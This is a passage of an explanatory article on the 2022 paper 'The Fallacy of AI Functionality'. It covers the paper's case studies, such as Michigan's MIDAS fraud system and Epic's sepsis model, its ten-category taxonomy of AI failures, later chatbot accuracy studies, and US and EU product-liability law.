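# "The Fallacy of AI Functionality": the argument that AI policy and risk debates wrongly assume AI works

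## What the paper argues and the assumption it attacks

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality," a 2022 paper on artificial intelligence (AI) policy, argues that many AI systems in everyday use do not do what their sellers claim, and that people who debate the harms of AI, including its critics, usually overlook this. It begins with a case from Michigan, where a computer system called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud.

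### The MIDAS case

In 2013, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with MIDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System). It wanted to stop improper payments, handle claims faster and cut more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff. In *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, a case study for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Charette puts the cost at $44.4 million and reports that suspected fraud then rose fivefold. MIDAS could issue a finding of fraud without the human review that the old system had required. The agency then charged a penalty of four times the disputed sum and could take money from the person's wages and tax refunds. In little more than a year, the amount it collected rose from around $3 million to more than $69 million, and the agency declared the project a success.

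Colvin, one of the accused, had received benefits in 2013 after a cleaning company let her go. She was eligible for them and couldn't understand what she had done wrong, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020). When the article was published, the agency had still not released details of the algorithm. Plaintiffs in class action lawsuits allege that the algorithm relied on bad assumptions, such as that the employer's stated reason for a job ending was correct.

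The paper's figure of "over 20,000" people wronged by MIDAS is, if anything, too low. It matches an early count from January 2017, when the Associated Press (2017) reported at least 20,000, with an error rate of 93 percent among the cases that the computer had decided alone. Seven months later, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the results of its own review in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Among the cases that nobody appealed, the computer alone had decided 40,195, and reviewers reversed 85 percent of those, or about 34,000. Investigators had looked at another 22,589 before the accusation stood, and reviewers reversed 44 percent of those. A University of Michigan (2024) explainer on the eventual $20 million settlement puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, which looks more like the number of computer-only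 decisions than the number of wrong ones.

The agency concluded that in most of the reversals, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. Three months earlier, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), it had named a different main cause for the 6,872 findings overturned in the batch then under review. In 72 percent of them, staff or software had averaged a worker's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March seemed to have done both at once. MIDAS may have had some value in detecting overpayments, but its fraud findings were wrong far more often than they were right.

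### The claim

Four people wrote the paper: Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; I. Elizabeth Kumar, a computer scientist at Brown University; Aaron Horowitz of the American Civil Liberties Union; and Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. They presented it in June 2022 at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

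Raji and colleagues argue that regulators should ask whether an AI system works before weighing its benefits against harms to, say, privacy or equal treatment. They think scholars, journalists and policymakers habitually skip this first question. A system that does not work has little or no benefit to weigh, and the question becomes why anyone is selling or using it. Someone who asked in 2014 how MIDAS should balance fraud prevention against claimants' privacy would have assumed that it was preventing fraud, which the agency had not shown. The rest of the paper sorts such failures into kinds and looks for laws that already cover them.

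This argument depends on what it means for a system to work. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" uses the word "functionality" to mean, roughly, whether a system does the job it is sold or deployed to do. The paper acknowledges that the term is hard to define more exactly and tries three definitions.

The dictionary defines functionality as fitness for a product's intended use. This definition helps in ordinary cases but is incomplete, because some intended uses are impossible. If a buyer wants software to predict something that nobody can predict, the problem is the task itself.

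Another option is to judge the system by its vendor's claims. But then a vendor who promises little, or promises in vague language, can hardly fail. MIDAS illustrates the problem. By the agency's published measures, it came in on time and under budget and found fraud that the old system had missed.

A third option is to ask whether the system meets the expectations of the people with a stake in it. But their expectations differ. The agency expected savings and recovered money, and claimants expected a correct decision. Expectations also come partly from marketing, so a definition based on them would still be influenced by hype.

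Raji and colleagues list kinds of failure instead of settling on a single definition of functionality. This is reasonable, since people can often agree that a thing is broken without agreeing on a general definition of "broken". But without a definition, there is no threshold, and so no way to say what share of deployed AI falls below it.

### Criti-hype and the functionality assumption

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" objects that critics of AI present the products as working, just as companies unsurprisingly do. It uses a term from Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, who calls criticism "criti-hype" when it accepts and repeats a technology's inflated claims in order to warn about it. For example, a campaigner who warns that an advertising algorithm can control people's minds accepts the advertiser's sales pitch but presents it as a danger instead of a benefit.

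"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" argues that criti-hype in AI takes the form of a functionality assumption, the premise that the systems under discussion work. People seldom state this premise, so it is easy to miss, but it shows in what they choose to worry about. The paper looks for it in five debates and in fears that people will lose control of a very intelligent system.

**Ethics guidelines.** In 2019 Anna Jobin and colleagues surveyed 84 sets of AI ethics principles from companies, governments and other bodies. Raji and colleagues conclude from the survey that few of these documents addressed the possibility that AI might not work as advertised. The sections on harm mostly concerned bad people misusing tools that worked. The sections on trust aimed to get the public to trust AI, as if that were plainly in the public's interest. Guidelines written with MIDAS in mind would presumably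 have started with whether a system deserved trust.

Many governments and companies want more people to be able to build AI because they think it is unfair or wasteful for a few institutions to hold the data and skills. Wider access is only a benefit if the technology works. The paper's example is the push during the COVID-19 pandemic to relax the rules on sharing medical data so that more people could develop diagnostic tools. Commentators raised concerns about privacy, security and discrimination, but for some time hardly anyone tested whether the tools were useful to doctors.

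In 2022, worries about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, centred on how convincing their text was and how propagandists might misuse it. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" calls these threats credible, but objects that they received much more attention than the danger of a company releasing a model to customers before it gave dependable answers.

**Fairness.** This is the most developed of the five examples and, I-beams to bricks, the one that bears the most weight in the paper.

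Much technical research on fairness looks for the best trade-off between a model's accuracy and its equal treatment of groups, which assumes that the model was accurate before anyone adjusted it. The same assumption appears in audits of AI hiring tools. These audits apply a rule of thumb from US regulators, under which each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. They rarely check validity, meaning whether the tool's scores are related to job performance. A program that picked candidates at random would select every group at about the same rate and pass the four-fifths test.

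"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" cites, as one example of the assumption, an article that Selbst, one of its own authors, published with Solon Barocas six years earlier. That article argued that US discrimination law would struggle with biased algorithms because a court could usually accept the statistical relationships behind them as valid.

Calls for explainable AI often assume that the system is right for reasons too complex for people to follow. With a system like MIDAS, it would be more useful to discover that the accusations had no good basis. Explanations can help expose this, so people can demand them without assuming that the system is right. But a clear account of how the agency averaged quarterly wages would not have made the accusations true.

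### How far the charge holds

The examples are well chosen, but their weakness is that Raji and colleagues picked them instead of sampling policy documents and counting how many ignored functionality. The survey by Jobin and colleagues comes closest to a count, but it was designed to sort guidelines by ethical principle, so it is an imperfect guide to what the guidelines left out about performance. There are also counterexamples, such as the 2019 guidelines from the European Commission's expert group on AI, which made technical robustness one of seven requirements and included accuracy and reliability under it.

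"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" acknowledges exceptions. US guidance on medical devices addresses whether a product works, and the draft of the EU's AI Act did so to a degree, although the authors thought it was mainly concerned with other issues. Makers of medical devices have long had to give regulators evidence of performance, and that practice carried over to AI when it entered the field. This suggests that the assumption that AI works is most common where no law requires proof. That claim is narrower than saying the assumption pervades the whole debate, and probably more defensible.

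A critic might also reply that assuming something for the sake of argument is no fallacy. Someone who opposes police use of facial recognition may say that it would be wrong even if it worked perfectly, which is a stronger objection because a better camera could not answer it. The reply seems right about people who knowingly set the question of performance aside and say so. The hiring audits did not do that. They left validity out, and a customer could easily read a pass as a sign that the product was sound.

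The paper opens with MIDAS, but the case supports less than its prominence might suggest. The system's best-documented fault, averaging wages over a quarter, is an arithmetic error that a clerk could have made by hand. The case is good evidence that governments will let unproven software make grave decisions, but much weaker evidence about how often machine learning fails, and almost no evidence about the language models that came later.

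### Whether the neglect continued

Official documents since 2022 are mixed on this point. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" criticised the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), among other bodies, for treating trustworthiness largely as a matter of whether people were willing to use a system. But NIST's position in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is very close to what Raji and colleagues wanted. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) says that a system must be "valid and reliable" to be trustworthy, and that the other characteristics, including safety, privacy and fairness, rest on this one. The chapter gives a system that is secure, private and transparent but inaccurate as an example of an undesirable one.

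NIST defines validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. This adds a requirement for evidence to the dictionary definition but, like that definition, doesn't address intended uses that are impossible. NIST partly fills this gap by making everyone involved responsible for first deciding whether AI is an "appropriate or necessary tool" for the purpose. The framework, which NIST is now revising, is voluntary, so it shows what a standards body thinks should come first but not whether vendors and buyers act on it.

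The other document is an international review of the science of AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which governments commissioned at a summit in Britain in 2023. The interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), had a section on "product functionality issues" and reprinted the paper's whole table of failures. It also applied the idea to newer systems. OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, and some lawyers took this as a reason to use it in practice. Courts then caught them citing cases that did not exist. Raji was in the group that wrote the report, so its use of the paper is not independent evidence that others had accepted the argument.

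The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), changed the heading to "reliability issues" and dropped the reprinted table, but kept the substance. It cites the paper three times and attributes failures both to technical limits and to misconceptions about what models can do, which lead people to use them for tasks they cannot perform. It adds that companies have an incentive to release products before anyone has evaluated them properly, and that without standard testing and documentation requirements, policymakers have difficulty verifying developers' claims.

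The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems had generally become more reliable over the previous year and fabricated answers less often, though they still made errors on more complex tasks. In one study it cites, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of medical questions. No combination of methods yet ensured the reliability that critical fields require. The report's main concern is agents, which take actions such as running code or sending data without a person approving each step. This leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake before it does damage.

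The 2026 table of reliability problems covers fabrication, faulty reasoning, unfamiliar inputs, misuse of tools and conflicts between agents, all of which are faults in how a system behaves. It drops impossible tasks and overstated claims as separate categories. These are faults in how people conceive of a product and sell it. The text does recommend giving users accurate information about what agents can do.

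The debate about misuse has also changed since the paper. The 2026 edition cites controlled studies and new benchmarks suggesting that AI can help substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone, though it says larger studies need to confirm this. The researchers tested whether the systems could provide this help before warning about it, so the paper's criticism that people assume AI works does not apply to them.

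By 2023, some official guidance on AI discussed functionality near the front. NIST treats it as a condition to settle before the others, as "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" does, while the international report gives it one section among the risks from malfunctions, next to bias and loss of control. These two documents can't show that the whole field has stopped assuming that AI works, and the paper's examples couldn't show that the whole field had made that assumption.

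## Ten ways an AI system can fail to work

To find AI systems that don't work, Raji and colleagues searched the AIAAIC repository, a spreadsheet of AI and automation incidents that journalism professionals compile. It listed more than 800 cases. They kept a case if somebody had presented the technology as AI, machine learning or data-driven, and if the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. That left 283 cases from 2012 to 2021. They tagged each one with what had gone wrong, met to merge and regroup the tags, and tagged the cases again. They ended up with ten categories in four groups.

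| Group | Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | No plausible link exists between the data and the thing to predict |
| | Practically impossible | Nobody has the data that the task needs |
| Engineering failures | Design failures | Developers choose the wrong inputs, targets or balance between kinds of error |
| | Implementation failures | Developers carry out a reasonable plan badly, or test the result too little |
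| | Missing safety features | Nothing stops a foreseeable error from doing harm |
| Post-deployment failures | Robustness issues | The system meets conditions unlike those of its development |
| | Failure under adversarial attacks | Somebody deliberately makes the system fail |
| | Unanticipated interactions | People use the system in a way its designers did not plan for |
| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities | Companies or researchers make claims that are provably untrue |
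| | Misrepresented capabilities | A seller offers the product for a purpose it cannot reliably serve |

Raji and colleagues illustrated the categories with well-known cases they picked from the press and academic papers. These examples are not a sample of the 283.

### Impossible tasks

In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper on software that they said could infer "criminality" from people's faces without racial bias. The Coalition for Critical Technology replied in an open letter that the only plausible link between a person's looks and crime is bias in who gets labelled a criminal. Software trained on police photographs might well find a pattern, but only in whom the police arrest, so better engineering could not make it infer criminality.

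Raji and colleagues call predictive policing "arguably" impossible in practice, because forecasting where crime will happen requires accurate records of past crime, which do not exist. Some victims don't report crimes, police record more crime in the places they patrol, and some records date from periods when the police were breaking the law.

This verdict seems too broad. Owners report most car thefts because their insurers want a police report, so a forecast of car theft would rest on fairly good data, whereas a forecast of drug dealing would mostly predict where officers go. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that arguments from impossibility sometimes rest on contested philosophical or moral grounds, and that critics may need evidence of other failures as well. They also note that a task can be practically impossible for one developer and feasible for another with better data. Calling a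 task impossible then means something closer to saying that it can't be done with the available records, which is still a good reason not to buy the product.

### Engineering failures

In 2011, Idaho began building a formula to set Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Some people's allowances then fell sharply. When the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho asked how the state had calculated them, officials called the method a trade secret. A class action lawsuit forced them to disclose it. The developers had based the formula on historical records but thrown out two-thirds of them because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense. Raji and colleagues class this as an implementation failure, since predicting need from past records might have been reasonable if the records had been sound.

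"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" puts the Epic Sepsis Model in the same category because its maker seems to have tested it too little. Epic Systems, a hospital software company, released the model in 2018 to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation, a test on patients outside the maker's own data. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, they found that the model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, that only 12 percent of its alarms were right, and that its AUC was 0.63. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't, so a coin flip would get 0.5. External validations at other hospitals put the AUC anywhere from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient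 Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 patient stays in four US health systems. The new version did better in all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But when the researchers set the alarm to catch 60 percent of cases, only 13 to 26 percent of alarms were correct.

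Most of those false alarms happen because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the model had its best AUC, about 18 in every 1,000 stays analysed involved sepsis, and the alarm would catch 11 of them. It would also go off in 39 (4 percent) of the other 982 stays, so only about one alarm in five would be right. Some hospitals may find that worthwhile, depending on how much disruption a false alarm causes. The old version is harder to defend, yet more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025.

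### A worked example: the English-test voice check

The paper's example of a design failure is a British case in which software helped decide who had cheated in an English test. In February 2014, the BBC programme *Panorama* exposed test centres where fluent speakers sat the speaking test in place of visa applicants. ETS, the American non-profit that provided the test, then used voice recognition software to look for the same voice under several names.

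According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), the software flagged 88 percent of all tests worldwide. Two trained listeners independently checked each match, and there was at least some doubt about 42 percent of them. ETS finally declared 33,663 of 58,458 UK tests (58 percent) invalid, called another 22,476 questionable, and cleared 2,222. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, revoked the visas of people with invalid results when it could confirm their identities.

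Raji and colleagues write that estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 percent. At those rates, ETS would have wrongly accused between about 340 and 10,100 people, if each of the 33,663 invalid tests belonged to a different person.

However, the two rates measure different things. The 1 percent comes from an expert whom the Home Office hired in 2016, who thought that fewer than 1 percent of people, or about 350, had been wrongly accused. The 30 percent is a typical error rate for human listeners, according to an expert for the National Union of Students, who put the software's own error rate at between 1 and 20 percent. For ETS to accuse an innocent person, the software and the listeners both had to be wrong. Taking the worst rate for each gives 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, and 6 percent of 33,663 is about 2,020, which is presumably how the students' expert arrived at a total of up to 2,000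 people. Neither expert estimated 10,100 wrongful accusations. The dispute was between roughly 350 and 2,000.

Neither estimate is reliable. Multiplying the rates assumes that the software and the listeners make unrelated mistakes, but two voices that the software mistakes for each other may well sound alike to a person, which would raise the total. If a false accusation required both of the two listeners to be wrong, and each was independently wrong 30 percent of the time, the total would fall to about 600. The share of accusations that were false also depends on how many people cheated, which nobody knew. The Home Office's expert started from a 2 percent error rate in a pilot for a different ETS test and assumed that the listeners had removed most of the errors. Neither expert knew what software ETS had used, and ETS had run no pilot or control group for this test.

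The National Audit Office concluded that cheating had been widespread, and courts convicted 25 people for organising it. But people with invalid or questionable results won about 40 percent of the first-level immigration appeals that courts heard. The Home Office had examined the reasons for only its first 385 losses. In 17 percent of those cases the person had proved their innocence, and in 57 percent nobody had proved that they cheated.

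Raji and colleagues call this a design failure because the system prioritized finding cheats over protecting the innocent, though they admit they are unsure how ETS tuned the software. The audit supports the simpler criticism that the Home Office cancelled visas before anyone had measured how often the method was wrong. That would make it a failure of testing, which the taxonomy puts under implementation.

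### Failures after deployment

Some systems fail only after customers start using them. In police facial recognition, an officer submits a photograph and the software returns likely matches, which are less reliable if the photograph is poor. According to documents obtained by the news site Motherboard, Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of one year's searches. Other police departments submitted sketches and celebrity photos.

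The manufacturer could reasonably object that the police were misusing a working product. Raji and colleagues reply that designers can prevent such misuse with instructions, warnings or error messages, and that a system without them does not function properly. This is persuasive for blurred photographs, since software can measure image quality and reject bad images, but less so if applied to every unusual thing a customer might do.

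### Communication failures

A product can also fail its users because of what the seller told them. In 2018, the ACLU of Northern California used Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service, to compare members of the US Congress with a database of police mugshots. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members, a disproportionate share of whom were people of colour.

Amazon objected that the ACLU had used Rekognition's default threshold. The system gives each possible match a confidence score and reports those above a threshold the customer chooses. Amazon said police should set it at 95 or 99 percent, which would have produced fewer false matches. But according to Raji and colleagues, Amazon had itself used 80 or 85 percent in blog posts and other marketing, and had given the advice to raise the threshold only in manuals that customers did not read. At least one police client claimed not to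 know that the default needed changing.

Amazon may have been right that Rekognition performed better at a 99 percent confidence threshold. The ACLU's test could not settle that, but it showed what results a police force might get with the default settings. The paper is not a neutral source on this dispute, because one of its authors worked for the ACLU and another, Raji, had published a similar test of Rekognition.

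### Judging the taxonomy

The paper opens with the sentence "Deployed AI systems often do not work." The taxonomy shows that deployed systems fail, but not how often. The 283 cases are ones that journalists noticed, out of an unknown number of systems in use, and Raji and colleagues do not report how many fell into each category. Journalists rarely cover software that works, but they also rarely cover software that quietly wastes a company's money. Many AI tools never get past a pilot, as Webb (2026) points out in *Why do so many AI tools end up in the AI graveyard?*, and those seldom harm anyone a journalist could interview. Raji and colleagues observe that AI failures are most visible in health care, partly because the field has rigorous ways of evaluating products. A field may therefore have more known failures just because it evaluates its products more carefully.

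The categories overlap. Idaho's formula appears under both implementation failures and missing safety features, because the officials who heard appeals felt they had no authority to question its results. Watson, which IBM promoted as an aid to cancer treatment, appears both as a practically impossible task, given the state of US medical records, and as a misrepresented product. The Epic model could go in three places. Its first version used antibiotic prescriptions as a predictor, so it partly relied on doctors having already suspected an infection, which is a design fault. Its uneven results between hospitals are a robustness issue. The overlap doesn't matter much if people use the taxonomy as a checklist, but it would make any count by category unreliable, and it matters in court, where liability can depend on which fault caused the harm.

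A few examples stretch the idea of not working. In one, officials celebrated a self-driving shuttle scheme in Columbus, Ohio, although residents of a poorer neighbourhood could not use the apps without a bank card or a data plan. The shuttles themselves may have driven well. Raji and colleagues had rejected "meeting stakeholder expectations" as a definition of functionality because it would bring in wider ethical concerns, but this example seems to bring them in anyway.

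### Do the categories fit chatbots?

The cases end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and most concern systems with one narrow job. Chatbots have no single job, but they can be tested on a particular use. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a large field study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested them on news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries gave the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions that audiences really ask. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

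They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, which affected 31 percent and included giving no source or citing one that does not support the claim. Significant inaccuracies, meaning errors that could materially mislead a reader, affected 20 percent. Gemini raised the overall figure, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, while the other three ranged from 30 to 37 percent.

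The broadcasters have a stake in the result, since they compete with chatbots for audiences and use the report to call for regulation. They also told each assistant to use the broadcasters' material where possible, which may have added to the sourcing errors. But they asked ordinary questions and did not choose them to make the assistants fail.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's tests with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 percent. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants, so the actual improvement may be larger. But the second round probably had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are hard for chatbots.

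Those models are now old, but newer ones still make errors. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises reporting by the US broadcaster NPR, describes a test from October 2026. Researchers working for a nonprofit asked seven chatbots how to vote in the US midterm elections. They judged 13.9 percent of the answers outdated or inaccurate, and thought 5.9 percent could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. Their makers, Anthropic and OpenAI, disputed parts of the findings. A month earlier, Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026) reported a failure rate of 57 percent on financial questions. The three studies used different questions and standards, so they do not establish a trend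 or an overall failure rate for chatbots.

Many of the errors fit the taxonomy. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Failing to keep up with a changing world is a robustness issue. So is changing an answer when the question is reworded, an error type on the list that the EBU and BBC published alongside the study. A chatbot that seldom declines questions it can't answer is missing a safety feature, and the assistants declined only 0.5 percent of all questions, down from 3 percent in the BBC's first round.

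Invented quotations are harder to classify. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave two quotations that the journalists could not find anywhere. OpenAI researchers, whom the EBU and BBC cite, argue that training and evaluation reward a model more for guessing than for expressing uncertainty. If they are right, invention is a design failure, but that category is too broad to help much because it also covers almost anything else that results from how developers train a model.

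The taxonomy fits a chatbot's misplaced confidence least well. It treats communication failures as things that companies, salespeople and researchers do, but a chatbot can itself give a misleading assurance in the same answer as the mistake, and more careful selling would not prevent that. For example, when a Finnish broadcaster asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it replied that they had not been, and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the space station instead of eight days.

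The taxonomy is also hard to apply to chatbots, because it mostly sorts failures by cause and people outside the company usually see only the wrong answer. In Idaho, it took a lawsuit to uncover the discarded records. When Copilot called Francis the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer, journalists could not tell whether the fault lay in the model's training, its web search or the way it combined the two.

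## Treating AI that does not work as a defective product

Raji and colleagues think focusing on failure makes AI easier to regulate. A product with no benefits to weigh against its harms shouldn't be on the market, and they think existing law can deal with most such products because courts and regulators have long experience with faulty goods.

### The routes in US law

| Route | What somebody has to show | What can follow |
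|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practices | The seller made a misleading claim that matters to consumers | An order to stop, with fines for breaking it |
| Unfair practices | The product is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh | The same |
| Product liability | A defect made the product unsafe and injured somebody | Compensation for the injury |
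| Implied warranty | The product is unfit for its ordinary use, or for a special purpose for which the buyer relied on the seller's judgement | Roughly the price paid |
| Fraud | The seller knowingly misrepresented the product, and the victim relied on that in good faith | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages or prosecution |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive and unfair practices, and most states have similar laws. To prove deception, the FTC doesn't need to show that the seller meant to mislead or that anyone was fooled. Unfairness is harder to prove because it involves weighing a product's harms against its benefits, but a product that does nothing useful has few benefits to outweigh the harms.

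Product liability protects bystanders as well as buyers. It can also help people who see a wrong answer but can't find out what caused it, because under the "malfunction doctrine" a court may accept circumstantial evidence of a defect when a product fails to do what it is plainly meant to do. The legal scholar Bryan Choi argues, however, that no amount of testing can guarantee bug-free software, so courts will struggle to say how much testing is enough. Raji and colleagues reply that the cases they describe involve failures so basic that the products should never have shipped.

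Warranty law is probably less useful than "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" suggests. Software sellers routinely disclaim implied warranties in their contracts, and warranty law mainly protects buyers. It might have helped Michigan recover some of what the state paid for MIDAS, but it would have done little for the people MIDAS flagged for fraud.

Discrimination cases also become easier. If a hiring test screens out one group more than another, the employer has to show that the test predicts job performance. A tool that predicts nothing fails that requirement before anyone argues about how much inequality is acceptable. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, though workers can still sue. Due process requires that government decisions not be arbitrary, and in 2016 a federal judge held that Idaho's formula for disability assistance was unconstitutional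 on that ground.

Raji and colleagues also recommend steps that don't involve the courts. Companies could audit their own systems before release, as aerospace firms do, and adapt the safety standards that carmakers use. Buyers could write performance requirements into their contracts. But companies rarely publish internal audits and have an obvious conflict of interest, so Raji and colleagues call self-regulation "far from adequate".

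### What the FTC has done

In April 2025, the FTC accused a company called Workado of falsely advertising a tool for distinguishing AI-written text from human writing. Workado had claimed 98 percent accuracy, but independent testing on general-purpose content found 53 percent. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the model behind the tool had learned to classify academic writing, whereas Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. The analysis describes the 53 percent as a result for AI-generated text. If so, it measures how often the tool detected AI writing, but not how often it mislabeled human writing as AI-generated, an error that could lead to someone losing their job.

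The FTC later approved a final order by a vote of 3–0. Workado may not make claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has reliable evidence, and each violation could cost it up to $53,088. The published terms include no fine for the original claim and no refunds. Under them, Workado can still sell the same detector if it describes it honestly. Raji and colleagues wanted products that don't work taken off the market, but a deception case may only stop a company from making the false claim while the product stays on sale.

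Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that could draft customer reviews, among other things. In December 2024 the FTC banned it from offering any service for that purpose. A year later, under new leadership and a White House policy of undoing orders that burdened AI innovation, the commission cancelled the ban. It explained in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the original complaint had not shown that Rytr's customers published false reviews or that consumers were likely to be injured. The commission added that it would continue to pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

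The Rytr case is decent evidence for the paper's legal argument. Rytr's product apparently worked, and the complaint was about how people might misuse it. A commission that wanted to go easier on AI companies dropped the case but kept the power to punish false claims of performance. However, it criticised the original complaint for asserting, without evidence, that the service had little or no legitimate use, so an agency that calls an AI product useless may need evidence for that claim.

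### Verdicts and settlements

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" says that defective software had never led to a product liability verdict. It says this was mainly because courts were reluctant to call software a product and most software faults caused only financial losses, which judges leave to contract law. The claim that there had been no such verdict was doubtful even in 2022, because an Oklahoma jury had found Toyota liable in 2013 for a fatal crash that the plaintiffs' experts blamed on faulty throttle software.

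A larger verdict came in August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*. George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, on. He was pressing the accelerator and doing 62 miles per hour when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet but gave no audible warning and didn't brake, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). It hit the Chevrolet, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, calls this the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly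 to Autopilot's operation.

It is less clear that the jury thought Autopilot had malfunctioned. Before the trial, the judge had dismissed the claims that Tesla had built the car wrongly and misrepresented it, which left the claims of defective design and failure to warn. According to a post from Marquette University Law School, the main design theories were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. The owner's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could also use it on a two-lane county road like this one. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, and he often got Autopilot back by shifting into park and then into drive. These faults count as missing safety features in the paper's taxonomy, and the steering itself may have worked as Tesla intended.

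The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), but it may still be overturned on appeal. The appeal was pending that summer, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

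Autopilot is part of a car, which is clearly a product. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the harder question of whether software on its own is a product. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) allowed most of her claims to proceed. It treated the app as a product where her claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions in the app. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

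The line between design and expression could hinder people who sue over a chatbot's mistakes. A missing age check is clearly part of the design, but a false answer consists of words, which courts don't generally treat as products. A July 2026 lawsuit may test this. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. If the allegation is true, this is a functionality failure in the paper's sense. Garcia's case fits less well because part of her complaint was that the app was designed to hold her son's attention, and it seems to have done that well.

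Claims that a company oversold its product have also had mixed results in court. In 2025, a federal judge in California let a fraud claim proceed over the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's statements about it. Tesla settled that case in September 2026, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The following month, an appeals court undid a class action over Tesla's self-driving claims, as Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reported. One obstacle in fraud cases is that the victim must have relied on the false claim. McGee, for instance, did not believe Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car.

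The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product. The rules apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write them into national law. They also make defects easier to prove. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence, or its product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, a court must presume a defect unless the company rebuts the presumption. But the directive only covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. People who lost only money because a system like MIDAS wrongly accused them of fraud couldn't recover it under the directive.

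### Products that partly work

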